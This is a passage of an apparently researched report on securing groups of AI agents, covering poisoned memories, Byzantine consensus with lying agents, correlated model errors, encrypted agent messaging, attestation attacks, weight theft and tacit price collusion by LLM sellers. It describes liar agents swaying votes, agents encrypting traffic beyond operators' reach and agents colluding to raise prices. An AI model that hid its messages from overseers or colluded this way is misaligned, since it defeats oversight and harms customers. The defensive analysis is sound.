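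Separating memory prevents one agent's poisoned entry from reaching the others, but each agent then has to learn the same lessons again. A reviewer could copy useful entries from the agents' private memories into a shared library that the agents can't edit, though reviewing takes time and the reviewer can make mistakes. Shorter memories also help because they raise the recovery rate. In one test by Gu and colleagues, cutting the albums from ten images to two lowered the share of agents producing the harmful sentence in round 16 from 78% to 54%. The image still spread, but more slowly, and agents with such short memories would also forget things they need.

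Modest defences can stop a message when they are combined. With *b* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.1, 75% of the agents end up infected. Halving the infection rate lowers this to 50%, and so does doubling the recovery rate. Doing both gives *b* = 0.4 and 2*r* = 0.4, so the message slowly dies out. It may still infect a few agents first, which is enough to do serious damage if one of them has the password to a payroll database.

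## Reaching agreement when some agents lie or are compromised

If an attacker takes over some agents in a group, the others may still have to make decisions together without knowing which agents to trust. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), illustrated this problem with generals who surround a city and must all attack or all retreat. They communicate by messenger, and traitors among them may send different messages to different generals.

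It is enough to solve this for one sender at a time. If every agent can reliably announce its vote to all the others, they end up with the same list of votes and can apply the same rule to it. A reliable announcement has to meet two conditions:

- All honest receivers settle on the same message.
- If the sender is honest, they settle on the message it sent.

### Three agents and one liar

Suppose agent A tells B and C either to publish a program or to hold it back. B and C then tell each other what A said. One of the three may lie, and nobody signs messages.

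If A is honest and C is the liar, A tells B and C to publish, but C tells B that A said "hold". If A is the liar, it may tell B to publish and C to hold, and C then truthfully tells B that A said "hold". Either way, B hears "publish" from A and "hold" from C. B must publish when A is honest, and since it can't tell the two situations apart, it must also publish when A is lying. By the same argument, C must follow what A told it and hold. So when A lies, B and C do different things. More rounds of messages don't help if the liar keeps its story consistent.

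Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. A sends its order to B, C and D, those three tell each other what they heard, and each goes with the majority of its three reports. If only D lies, B and C each have two reports of "publish" against one of "hold". If A lies, the other three are honest and all see the same three reports, so they make the same choice.

In general, n agents can cope with f liars only if

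n ≥ 3f + 1.

The proof starts from the fact that three agents cannot reach agreement if one of them lies. If 300 agents could reach agreement despite 100 liars, three agents could each simulate 100 of them. One liar among the three would control only 100 simulated agents, so the three could still reach agreement, which contradicts the starting fact. By the same argument, a group of 1,000 can tolerate at most 333 liars.

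Lamport and colleagues' method reaches this limit but takes f + 1 rounds and up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages. Ten agents with three liars could need 3,024 messages, and 1,000 agents with 333 liars could need a number with 975 digits. Later protocols need far fewer messages because they collect votes. A group of 1,000 typically requires 667 votes to decide. Any two sets of 667 voters share at least 334 members, at least one of whom is honest and won't vote for two conflicting decisions.

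### Signatures and deadlines

Digital signatures remove the one-third limit if messages arrive within a known time. C can no longer claim that A said "hold" without showing an order that A signed. If A signs two contradictory orders, B and C discover this when they compare the orders, and both use a default such as "hold". A secure line between A and C wouldn't be enough, because C has to prove to B what A sent.

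With signatures, the honest agents can agree on what a sender said no matter how many agents lie, but tolerating f liars still takes f + 1 rounds. With fewer rounds, the liars could withhold a second signed order until the last round and show it to only one honest agent, which would have no time to warn the others. To prevent this, each agent that forwards an order adds its own signature, and an order that arrives in the last round must carry f + 1 signatures. At least one of these belongs to an honest agent, which has already sent the order to everyone.

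Agents can agree on what everyone said and still make a bad decision. If 600 of 1,000 agents are liars, the honest 400 can establish exactly how everyone voted but lose the vote.

The method also depends on deadlines, since an agent must know when to stop waiting. That requires a maximum time for writing and delivering a message, and clocks that roughly agree. The maximum is hard to set for AI agents, because one step may take seconds or hours. The July agent that gave others 40 seconds to object set its deadline without any such maximum.

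### Delays without a limit

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision when even one participant might stop working. This is true even though nobody lies in their model and every message to a working participant eventually arrives, because the other participants can't tell whether one has stopped or is just slow.

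The proof starts from the value, 0 or 1, that each participant starts with. Suppose these values always determined the decision. If a set of values that leads to 0 were changed one participant at a time into a set that leads to 1, then at some point changing a single participant's value would flip the decision. But that participant might stop before sending anything, and the others would then have to make the same decision whichever value it held. So at least one set of starting values leaves the decision open. The rest of the proof shows that some order of delivering messages keeps it open forever.

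This rules out a guarantee, but groups can still agree in practice because such an unlucky order may be very improbable. Protocols commonly work around the result by assuming that delays eventually stay within some limit, or by making random choices so that the group decides with probability 1.

Signatures don't remove the one-third limit when message delays have no bound. In a group of 1,000 with up to 333 liars, an agent can't count on receiving more than 667 messages, because the liars may stay silent. The missing 333 may instead be slow honest agents, in which case 333 of the 667 messages could come from liars and only 334 from honest agents. With one more liar, the honest agents could be in the minority.

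### Agents that try to agree by talking

All these results assume that honest participants follow the protocol exactly. Ordinary code can do that, but a language model that is simply asked to reach agreement often doesn't.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer it. In each round, it sent everyone a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if they all held the same number and one of them had started with it.

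Without any liars, the agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Agents running Qwen3-14B succeeded more often than those running the smaller Qwen3-8B (67.4% against 15.8%), and groups of 4 succeeded more often than groups of 16 (46.6% against 33.3%). Merely warning the Qwen3-14B agents that liars might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. A program that always picked the smallest number would have succeeded every time in one round.

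The researchers then added one to four liars to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Success fell further, mostly because groups ran out of time, and they rarely stopped on a wrong result. The voting rule probably contributed. With four liars, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop, so one hesitant agent could keep the game going. Four liars among twelve agents also exceeds the theoretical limit, though one to three don't. The liars had to send everyone the same message, which made the task easier than the generals' problem.

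Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested a similar game with a simple filter written in code. They used 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and liars that tried to split the group by proposing very high or very low numbers. The filter sorts the proposals and removes the highest and lowest before passing the rest to the model. In the test below, it removed six from each end.

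| Liars added to 15 honest agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the difference is large. In theory, 15 honest agents can cope with seven liars, but the agents without a filter failed with far fewer. The filter helped even without liars, probably because it left each agent with only about three numbers to choose from. However, the liars didn't know about the filter, so they had no reason to avoid the extreme proposals it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range.

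These models are small, and leading models would probably do better, but there is little reason to have any model count votes. Code can collect the votes, check the signatures and apply the threshold, while the model only decides how to vote. A liar can then vote badly but can't persuade the others to reject the result. When agents run the protocol by talking, every honest agent that makes a mistake counts as faulty. If 200 of 1,000 agents make mistakes, the group can tolerate only 133 liars.

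Code can only count votes for identical options, though. Two agents may describe the same plan in different words, so one agent has to write an exact version for the others to vote for or against. Talking is still useful for working out what to vote on.

### Votes weighted by confidence

Some designs give more influence to agents that seem more reliable. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which agents adopt answers from more confident neighbours, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. The scheme measures confidence either by asking the agent or by analysing the model's internal vectors. With the second method, groups of seven agents chose the right answer every time, even when six were "Byzantine".

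This result doesn't overturn the one-third limit, because the six faulty agents ran weaker models and weren't trying to deceive anyone. The experiment also used just ten questions per task, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one didn't. The result mainly supports the idea that a model's internal vectors can show when it is likely to be wrong.

A lying agent can claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* with four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and three liars that gave a weaker model's answers with a stated confidence of 100%. When answers were weighted by stated confidence, a majority of the honest agents ended up with the right answer only 10% of the time on a set of competition maths problems.

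In the alternative, each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to a fixed number that it scores below its own, and reconsiders its answer in light of the rest. This raised the result to 93%. Three liars out of seven exceeds the one-third limit, but that limit applies to agents that cannot check what they are told, and these agents could check the maths.

However, the honest agents got every problem right before they communicated, so they would have done better to ignore each other. The method is more useful for weaker agents. In another test with one liar, agents running a small Qwen model improved from about 43% to 60% on maths problems in one network. The method also depends on the receiver's judgement, and an overconfident agent may discard correct answers. Lee and colleagues tested it only on groups of seven and nine, with one kind of liar.

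### Votes weighted by past conduct

Reputation is harder to fake than confidence because an agent has to earn it. A simple scheme might start every agent with a weight of 1 and halve it after each proven mistake. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a weighted protocol for language models. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes that protocol as replacing one vote per agent with votes weighted by reputation.

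The proofs for the weighted protocol still assume that at most a third of the members are faulty. With unequal weights, the limit that matters is a third of the total weight, which far fewer than a third of the members may hold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents have excellent records and a weight of 10 each, while the other 900 have a weight of 1 each. The total weight is 1,900, so an attacker who takes over 64 of the trusted agents controls more than a third of it. With equal votes, the attacker would need 334 agents.

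Reputation also requires a way to find out later who was right. Tests can show this for code, but many decisions have no such check. If agents gain reputation by agreeing with the majority, the scheme punishes an agent that is right when the others are wrong. An attacker can also build up reputation by behaving well on small decisions, then lie on an important one. And if new members start with full weight, an agent with a bad record can rejoin under a new name.

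A record of good behavior is especially weak evidence that copies of the same agent will keep behaving well, because a thousand copies may all behave well for months and then all fail on the same malicious input.

### A flaw that every copy shares

If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, an average of 100 will be. The chance that at least 334 are compromised, which is enough to break the one-third limit, is about one in 10⁸⁹. But if all the agents are copies with a common flaw, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding it, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are compromised together. The average is 100 in both cases, but the protocol protects the group only in the first.

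He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, point out that copies can also fail together without an attacker. In their example, several agents review a request to let a software account change a live system instead of only reading from it. They all receive the same evidence, follow the voting rules and sign correctly, so the protocol works as designed, yet they wrongly approve a change that breaks the system's security boundary.

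To account for this, He and Yu add a second number to the usual limit on liars, the maximum number of honest agents that might approve the same bad proposal at once. If a group of 1,000 has 100 liars and up to 300 honest agents might make the same mistake, a bad proposal could get 400 votes, so a threshold of 667 is safe. No threshold helps if the honest agents are all copies that might make the same mistake, because a bad proposal could then get all 1,000 votes.

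### Mixing models

Using several models can help, but using only two can be worse than using one. The table is for a hypothetical 1,000 agents divided equally among the models. For each model, an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw that compromises all its copies.

| Models | Copies of each | Compromised models the group tolerates | Chance that the group fails |
|---|---|---|---|
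| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 500 | 0 | 19% |
| 4 | 250 | 1 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 50 | 6 | 0.24% |

If the agents run on two models, an attacker can disrupt agreement by finding a flaw in either one. To tolerate the compromise of any one model, a group needs at least four, with each running fewer than a third of the agents.

The figures for larger mixtures also depend heavily on the models being independent. An additional 2% chance of a flaw that works on all ten models would raise the group's risk from 1.3% to about 3.3%, and adding more models couldn't bring it below 2%.

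Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer almost every time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

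Comparing the models' shared errors with random picking overstates how dependent the models are on each other, because some wrong answers are more tempting and would attract independent judges too. But a vote still goes wrong when models share a mistake, whatever the reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

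*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their successes, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always succeed and fail together. This leaves limited room for models to correct each other. If every pair among 1,000 agents had a correlation of 0.38, the share of right answers would vary from problem to problem about as much as it would with 2.6 independent agents (1 / 0.38 ≈ 2.6).

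Mixing different models improves voting more than adding copies of one model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Programs from the same model failed together more often than programs from different models, so mixed groups gained more from voting. But the gains were less than half of what they would be if the programs failed independently, and no combination beat the best single model. A group that doesn't know which of its models is best could still benefit from a vote.

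These studies measured ordinary mistakes, which are only a rough guide to how often one attack would compromise several models. Two models may fail on different maths problems and still obey the same malicious instruction. But a stolen password may compromise a single agent, whatever model it runs. Using different models also doesn't help much if all the agents download their instructions from one server, as Moltbook's do.

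The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes derive their models from common ones, and recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes. For security, it would make sense for that test to include trying each attack that succeeds on one model against all the others.

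Some decisions can also be checked without relying on the models' votes. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. The vote often failed to select that answer, but someone who looked up the law might have identified it.

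## Encrypted groups, verified identities and protection against theft

Every method of counting votes assumes that the group knows who its members are. Outsiders who join unnoticed can vote, and anyone who can read the channel learns whatever the agents tell each other. Messaging Layer Security (MLS) keeps a list of a group's members, lets them check who sent each message, and encrypts messages so that only current members can read them. Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues (2023) specify it in *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. They had group chats between people in mind, but MLS works the same way for agents.

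### A tree of keys

The simplest way to encrypt a group's messages is to give every pair of members its own key. A group of 1,024 would need 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 keys, and a member would have to encrypt each message 1,023 times to reach everyone. If the whole group shares one secret instead, the sender encrypts each message only once. However, the group needs a new secret whenever a member leaves or a thief copies a member's keys, and sending it to the others one by one takes over a thousand encryptions.

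MLS puts the members at the bottom of a tree. In a group of eight agents, A to H, each agent has its own key pair. A and B also share a key pair, as do C and D, E and F, and G and H. A to D share another, as do E to H, and all eight share the one at the top. Each agent knows only the private keys on the path from its own place to the top, but every agent knows all the public keys. Any agent can therefore send something to E, F, G and H by encrypting it once, with the public key those four share.

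Suppose a thief copies all of A's private keys. A then replaces every key on its path. It picks a random secret for the key it shares with B, puts that secret through a one-way function to get the one for A to D, and repeats the step to get the one for the whole group. It needs only three encryptions to pass them on:

| New secret | A encrypts it with the public key of | Agents that can read it |
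|---|---|---|
| For A and B | B | B |
| For A to D | C and D | C, D |
| For all eight | E to H | E, F, G, H |

B can calculate the second and third secrets from the first, and C and D can calculate the third from the second. Nobody can calculate an earlier secret from a later one, so C never learns the key that A and B share. The thief can't read any of the three secrets, because A encrypted them with keys that were never on A's path.

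Doubling the group adds one level to the tree and one encryption to each update, so the number of encryptions grows with the logarithm of the group's size. A group of 1,024 has ten levels of shared keys, and an update takes ten encryptions instead of 1,023.

### Joining, leaving and recovering from a theft

An agent that wants to join publishes a signed public key in advance. Any member can then add the agent and send it a welcome message encrypted with that key. The agent uses this message to work out the group's current secret. It can read all messages sent from then on, but none sent earlier.

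To leave, an agent has to ask another member to remove it, because whoever removes a member knows the group's new secret. The remaining members delete the shared keys that the departing agent knew, and the member removing it sends the others a new secret. The deleted keys leave gaps in the tree, so sending the secret can take more encryptions than an update, but at most 18 in an otherwise full tree of 1,024.

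Recovery from theft works only if the attacker no longer controls A's computer, because an attacker who still does gets the new keys as well. The protection starts only when the other members have processed the update, so members need to update regularly. Barnes and colleagues suggest intervals of hours or days. The July agents averaged about 14,000 messages and files a day, and a group that busy would probably want shorter intervals.

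MLS also protects messages sent before a theft. Members delete each message key after using it, so a thief who arrives later can't decrypt old traffic. Agents weaken this protection because they keep messages they have read as plain text in their history, and a thief who copies the history doesn't need any keys. Restoring an agent's computing environment to an earlier state, as happened to one of the July agents, could also bring back deleted keys.

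If the group lets newcomers add themselves, a thief who has stolen an agent's signature key can take that agent's place. The IETF standard suggests requiring a second secret that members received by some other route, so that the thief would have to steal both.

### When updates stop being cheap

The saving depends on the tree having few gaps, meaning subgroups without a shared key. If E to H have no shared key, for example, A has to encrypt its secret separately for smaller subgroups or single agents. Newcomers also cause extra work because they don't initially know the shared keys above them. The gaps close as members make their own updates.

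A new group's key tree has the most gaps. If one agent creates a group of 1,024 by adding all the others at once, few of them share keys yet, and the next update can take 1,023 encryptions, as many as without a tree. At least 512 agents, one from each of the bottom pairs, must make updates before the tree is full. Agents that run for only an hour might never fill it.

Combining changes can also lose the saving in encryptions. Members can propose new keys and let one member apply all the proposals together, but each proposal deletes the shared keys above the agent that made it. If every member makes a proposal at once, all the shared keys are deleted, and the change again takes up to 1,023 encryptions.

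Separate updates have other drawbacks. Every member has to receive and process each one, so if 1,024 agents each update once an hour, the group handles over a million deliveries an hour. Ordinary code can do this without using up the agents' context. But each update also has to build on the previous one, and with one every 3.5 seconds, two agents will sometimes send theirs at the same time, and the group can accept only one. According to the IETF standard, a member of a busy group may never get its change accepted.

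Somebody therefore has to decide the order of changes. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, by Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, explains how to build a messaging system around the protocol. They expect most systems to leave the order to the server that delivers the messages. Agents could agree on it among themselves, but that brings back the consensus problem, with the same limits on liars and delays. The architecture allows for groups of up to hundreds of thousands of members, but a group whose agents constantly start and stop would probably run into trouble at a much smaller size.

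### What servers and members can still do

The server that delivers messages can't read or forge them. If Moltbook's agents had encrypted their private messages this way, the exposed database would not have revealed the keys and passwords they contained. The server can still see how often a group sends messages, and sometimes who belongs to it. It can also drop messages, so an attacker who controls it can block the update that would lock out a thief.

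The service that vouches for members' identities needs far more trust. It is the group's root of trust, meaning that other proofs of identity depend on it. An attacker who takes it over can present a new key as belonging to any member and join under that name. A public log of the keys issued under each name could help the real owner notice this, though it wouldn't prevent it.

MLS doesn't prevent members from misusing the group either. Any member can add or remove others unless the software using MLS restricts this, so one compromised agent can let an attacker in. A member can also publish everything it reads, or send a faulty update that works for some agents and locks others out. To catch faulty updates, a group can wait for confirmation from one member in each part of the tree that received a separate secret, which takes ten confirmations in a full tree of 1,024 members.

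### Signed agent cards

Agents from different companies need to find each other before they can form a group. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), each agent has an agent card, a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. If the card is unsigned, anyone who can alter the file can redirect requests to a different agent.

A2A 1.0 lets publishers sign their cards, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes the steps. The publisher's program first puts the card into a standard form, because two files with the same content in a different order would otherwise have different hashes. It then signs the result and adds the key's name and an address where readers can download the key. A reader puts the card into the same standard form, fetches the key and checks the signature.

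As on the July agents' board, a valid signature proves little if the reader accepts whatever key comes with it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that readers need a policy on whose signatures to accept and what to do when a publisher cancels a key. The operator has to supply that policy. Signing is also optional, and readers are expected to check a signature only if there is one, so an attacker might get past a lenient reader by removing the signature.

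A signed card doesn't protect the messages that follow. Chapman (2026) argues in *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* that existing protocols protect each connection and identify the caller, but don't encrypt the messages themselves or give the recipient lasting proof of what the other agent claimed. Chapman's experimental draft adds MLS encryption to messages between agents.

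### SLIM and its optional encryption

Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM) also uses MLS. Its developer, AGNTCY (2026), presents it as a secure way to carry A2A messages, with end-to-end encryption between agents. Servers forward messages by name. A name consists of an organisation, a section within it, a service and an identifier derived from the particular agent's verified identity.

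Each group has a moderator that invites and removes members. This settles who controls membership, which MLS leaves open, but it also makes the moderator an obvious target for attackers. Managing membership doesn't give the moderator authority over the group's work, so it isn't a central controller.

Encryption in SLIM depends on the settings, although AGNTCY's description makes it sound standard. *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)*, a draft specification from Cisco (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026), makes both MLS and the check that an agent's name matches its verified identity optional. With MLS switched off, the servers that forward messages can read them.

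### Specifications and actual use

MLS is a finished standard, but there is little public evidence that agents use it much. AGNTCY has released a first version of SLIM and describes a demonstration in which agents monitoring several computing clusters communicate through it. The demonstration shows that the design can work, but it isn't evidence that companies rely on it. Both of A2A's software kits can sign and check cards, but nobody seems to have published how many cards are signed. The drafts by Chapman and by Muscariello and colleagues are not IETF standards, and anyone may submit such a draft.

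The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), for a project on identifying agents and controlling what they may do. It invited comments until 2 April, including on how to audit agents and how to stop an agent's owner from denying what it did (NIST, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

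The project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, it would also examine ways to trace each action to an agent and then to the person who gave that agent permission. Tracing would be especially useful for groups, where an instruction may pass through many agents before one acts on it.

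### What attestation proves

A signature identifies whoever holds a key, but a group may also want to know what software is using that key. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. It is usually combined with confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory so that other programs, and even the machine's administrator, can't read it.

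In a typical design, the processor calculates a hash of the protected program when it starts. The program generates a key pair, and the processor signs the hash and the new public key with the machine's attestation key. A remote agent checks this signature using certificates from the chip maker, which is the root of trust, and compares the hash with the one it expects. If both checks pass, the agent can encrypt messages with the program's public key.

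The checks are evidence that the expected software started on a genuine chip. They don't show that the software is safe, and a malicious message can still manipulate a model in a protected environment. The checks also don't distinguish between copies of a program, which all have the same hash, so the group still needs a registry with a separate key for each agent.

The machine's owner also keeps the ability to switch it off, delay its messages, watch when it communicates, start more copies of the same program, and open its case.

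### The physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, a current type, and recorded the data passing between the two. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. Two other attacks on protected environments, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier and worked on older DDR4 memory.

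The processor had encrypted the data, but SC Media explains that Intel and AMD chips use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can therefore see when a value repeats. The researchers used these repetitions to work out secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

An attacker who has an attestation key can sign a false statement about any software. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers forged a statement with a nonsensical hash, and that it passed the check at Intel's highest level of trust. They also used the keys to undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, so an attacker could run a model without protection while making it appear protected.

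The attack requires physical access to the machine, as SecurityWeek notes, so guards and locked doors protect the memory of servers in a data centre. These measures don't protect a group against forged statements, because an attacker can buy a server and extract its key. A group that accepts any genuine chip would accept the forgery, so it would be safer to accept only machines that the operator has registered.

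Intel and AMD don't think their chips should have to withstand physical attacks, and neither plans a fix. Attestation is still useful against remote hackers and against administrators who can't touch the hardware, but it offers much weaker protection against an owner with physical access to the machine.

### Stolen weights and proof of membership

A copy run from stolen weights has the same knowledge and style as the originals, so other agents can't identify it as an outsider by asking it questions. Training a password into the model wouldn't help, because the thief would get the password along with the weights.

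A secret key stored outside the weights does help. The group sends the newcomer a random number, and the newcomer has to return it with a valid signature. A stolen copy fails this test unless the thief has also stolen the key or can get a genuine agent to sign the number. Getting a genuine agent to sign is easier if the agent handles the key itself, since the thief might send a message that persuades it to sign anything, so a separate program should hold the key and follow strict rules about what to sign. Special hardware can prevent anyone from copying the key, but an attacker who controls the agent may still be able to request signatures.

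Weights and keys also need different protection because they differ in size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending it over a connection limited to 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, which gives somebody a chance to notice. An Ed25519 private key is 32 bytes and fits in any message, so limiting outgoing data doesn't protect it.

In 2024, the research organisation RAND published the best-known framework for protecting model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, Irregular, the framework identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and defines five security levels. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, level 3 cybercrime groups and insiders, and level 5 should have a plausible chance against top-priority operations by the most capable states.

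Little is public about how AI companies now protect their model weights. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that companies don't state their security level publicly and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, but expects companies to restrict weights to data centres. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first attempt to turn level 5 into requirements for data centres, so that level was still a goal two years after RAND defined it.

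The methods and know-how that make models better are harder to guard than the models' weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to attack this knowledge. A company can keep its weights in a few places, but know-how is spread across code, documents and conversations, and some of it is short enough to pass on in a brief chat. Agents that do AI research presumably put a lot of it in their messages, so a thief who reads their shared channel could learn how to build a better model without access to the weights.

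### Who should hold the keys

Encryption that keeps out thieves can also keep out the operator responsible for the agents. METR could count and classify the July agents' messages because the agents hadn't encrypted most of them. Investigators also need to read old messages, but MLS deletes the keys that decrypt them.

An operator that runs all the agents can avoid much of this conflict by recording each message after the recipient decrypts it, which does not require the group's keys. However, the record must be stored where the agents cannot access it, and it will not include messages that the operator's agents never open.

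Alternatively, an operator can add an auditing program to the MLS group as an ordinary member. The agents can see it in the member list, and it receives each new secret automatically. It can read every message but can't forge another member's messages, because each member signs with its own key. The software around MLS must prevent the agents from removing the auditor or starting a second group without it.

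The auditor's archive would attract thieves, so no single person should be able to open it. One method splits the key among several people using points on a line. Suppose the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. Three people each receive one point, (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key at x = 0, but one person can't, because many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders, so that one point reveals nothing about the key. The operator should also eventually delete old messages, though this limits how far back an investigation can go.

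Each agent's signing key should stay in the separate program that signs for that agent. If the operator kept a copy, nobody could be sure whether the agent or an employee had signed an order. The operator only needs the power to cancel signing keys, through a registry that the agents can't change. The key that decrypts the weights should go only to registered machines that pass attestation. No agent should control a key that the operator needs to read the archive or stop the group, because a compromised agent could then refuse to hand it over.

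## When coordination becomes collusion: prices, task allocation and copies

An operator that reads every message may still miss collusion, because agents can sometimes collude without sending any. Suppose two shops each let an agent set the price of the same kettle. Both agents charge $40, although competition would normally bring the price down to $30.

The agents may have explicitly agreed, through messages, to charge $40. Or they may never have communicated, and each keeps its price at $40 because it expects the other to respond to a cut with a cut of its own. Economists call this tacit collusion. Alternatively, both may be copies of one model that treats $40 as a normal price for a kettle, in which case their behaviour is only similar, and neither takes the other into account.

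Customers pay $40 in all three cases, but antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as Lee (2026) points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, so it is uncertain whether the law covers tacit collusion. Blocking the agents' messages would stop only the first kind. To tell the other two apart, a researcher can make one agent cut its price and watch how the other responds. An agent that is colluding tacitly should punish the cut, while one that merely prefers $40 should ignore it.

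### The threat that keeps prices high

A standard calculation shows when such a threat is strong enough. Suppose n sellers offer identical products, and customers always buy from the cheapest. If all the sellers charge the monopoly price, they split a total profit of M per day equally. A seller that charges slightly less takes all the customers for a day and earns almost M. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, so nobody makes a profit again.

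Whether the cut pays depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a seller values a dollar of profit tomorrow compared with a dollar today. Keeping the price high is worth

M/n + δM/n + δ²M/n + … = (M/n) / (1 − δ).

A price cut is worth M. Keeping the price high is therefore at least as good if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For sellers to keep prices high, the discount factor δ has to be at least 0.5 with two sellers, 0.9 with ten and 0.999 with a thousand. If M is $100 and δ is 0.9, each of two sellers can expect profits worth $500 from keeping its price high, compared with $100 from cutting it. Each of ten sellers can expect exactly $100, and each of twenty only $50, so any of the twenty would earn more by cutting its price.

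Larger numbers should therefore make collusion harder, but sellers that change their prices every day can meet the threshold even in large groups. A seller that discounts the future by 5% a year has a daily discount factor of about 0.99987, which in this model is high enough to sustain collusion among more than 7,000 sellers.

Mistakes are probably a bigger obstacle for large groups. If each seller has a 0.1% chance per day of cutting its price by accident, two sellers will go about 500 days on average before the first accident, and a thousand sellers will go less than two days. The punishment is permanent, so a single accident ends the collusion. Collusion would survive accidents better with a milder punishment, but the sellers would have to settle on one without discussing it.

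### Experiments with two to five sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two sellers, each a simple program that learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. The programs could not communicate, yet their prices rose above the competitive level. According to Lee, they learned to punish price cuts and then return to the high price, as expected under tacit collusion. Later researchers disputed some results of this kind, because a program can also get stuck on a high price if it stops trying lower ones too early.

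Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the experiment with agents running GPT-4 and told them to maximise long-run profit. These agents also reached high prices without communicating, and much faster. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went. The agents' written plans often mentioned the danger of a price war.

Both experiments used two sellers and identical software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of sellers in a similar market. Its agents ran DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and were told to value future profits.

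| Sellers | Discount factor needed in the simple model | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3% |

The drop from three sellers to five fits the theory, but the rise from two to three doesn't. The way of measuring may explain part of the rise. Adding sellers lowers the competitive price and raises the price that would maximise their joint profit, which widens the gap between them. In Lee's version of the market, the joint-profit price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. Three sellers can therefore charge a higher percentage above the competitive price than two without being better at colluding.

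Larger groups also took longer to settle. Five sellers didn't reach stable collusion in the time available, but they might have in a longer run.

### Mixing models in one market

Some models can collude even in a market with four sellers. Lee ran four-seller markets for 200 rounds, using the cheapest current models from four companies with reasoning set to the minimum: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. The agents saw everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds but couldn't communicate. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximize the sellers' joint profit was 2.05.

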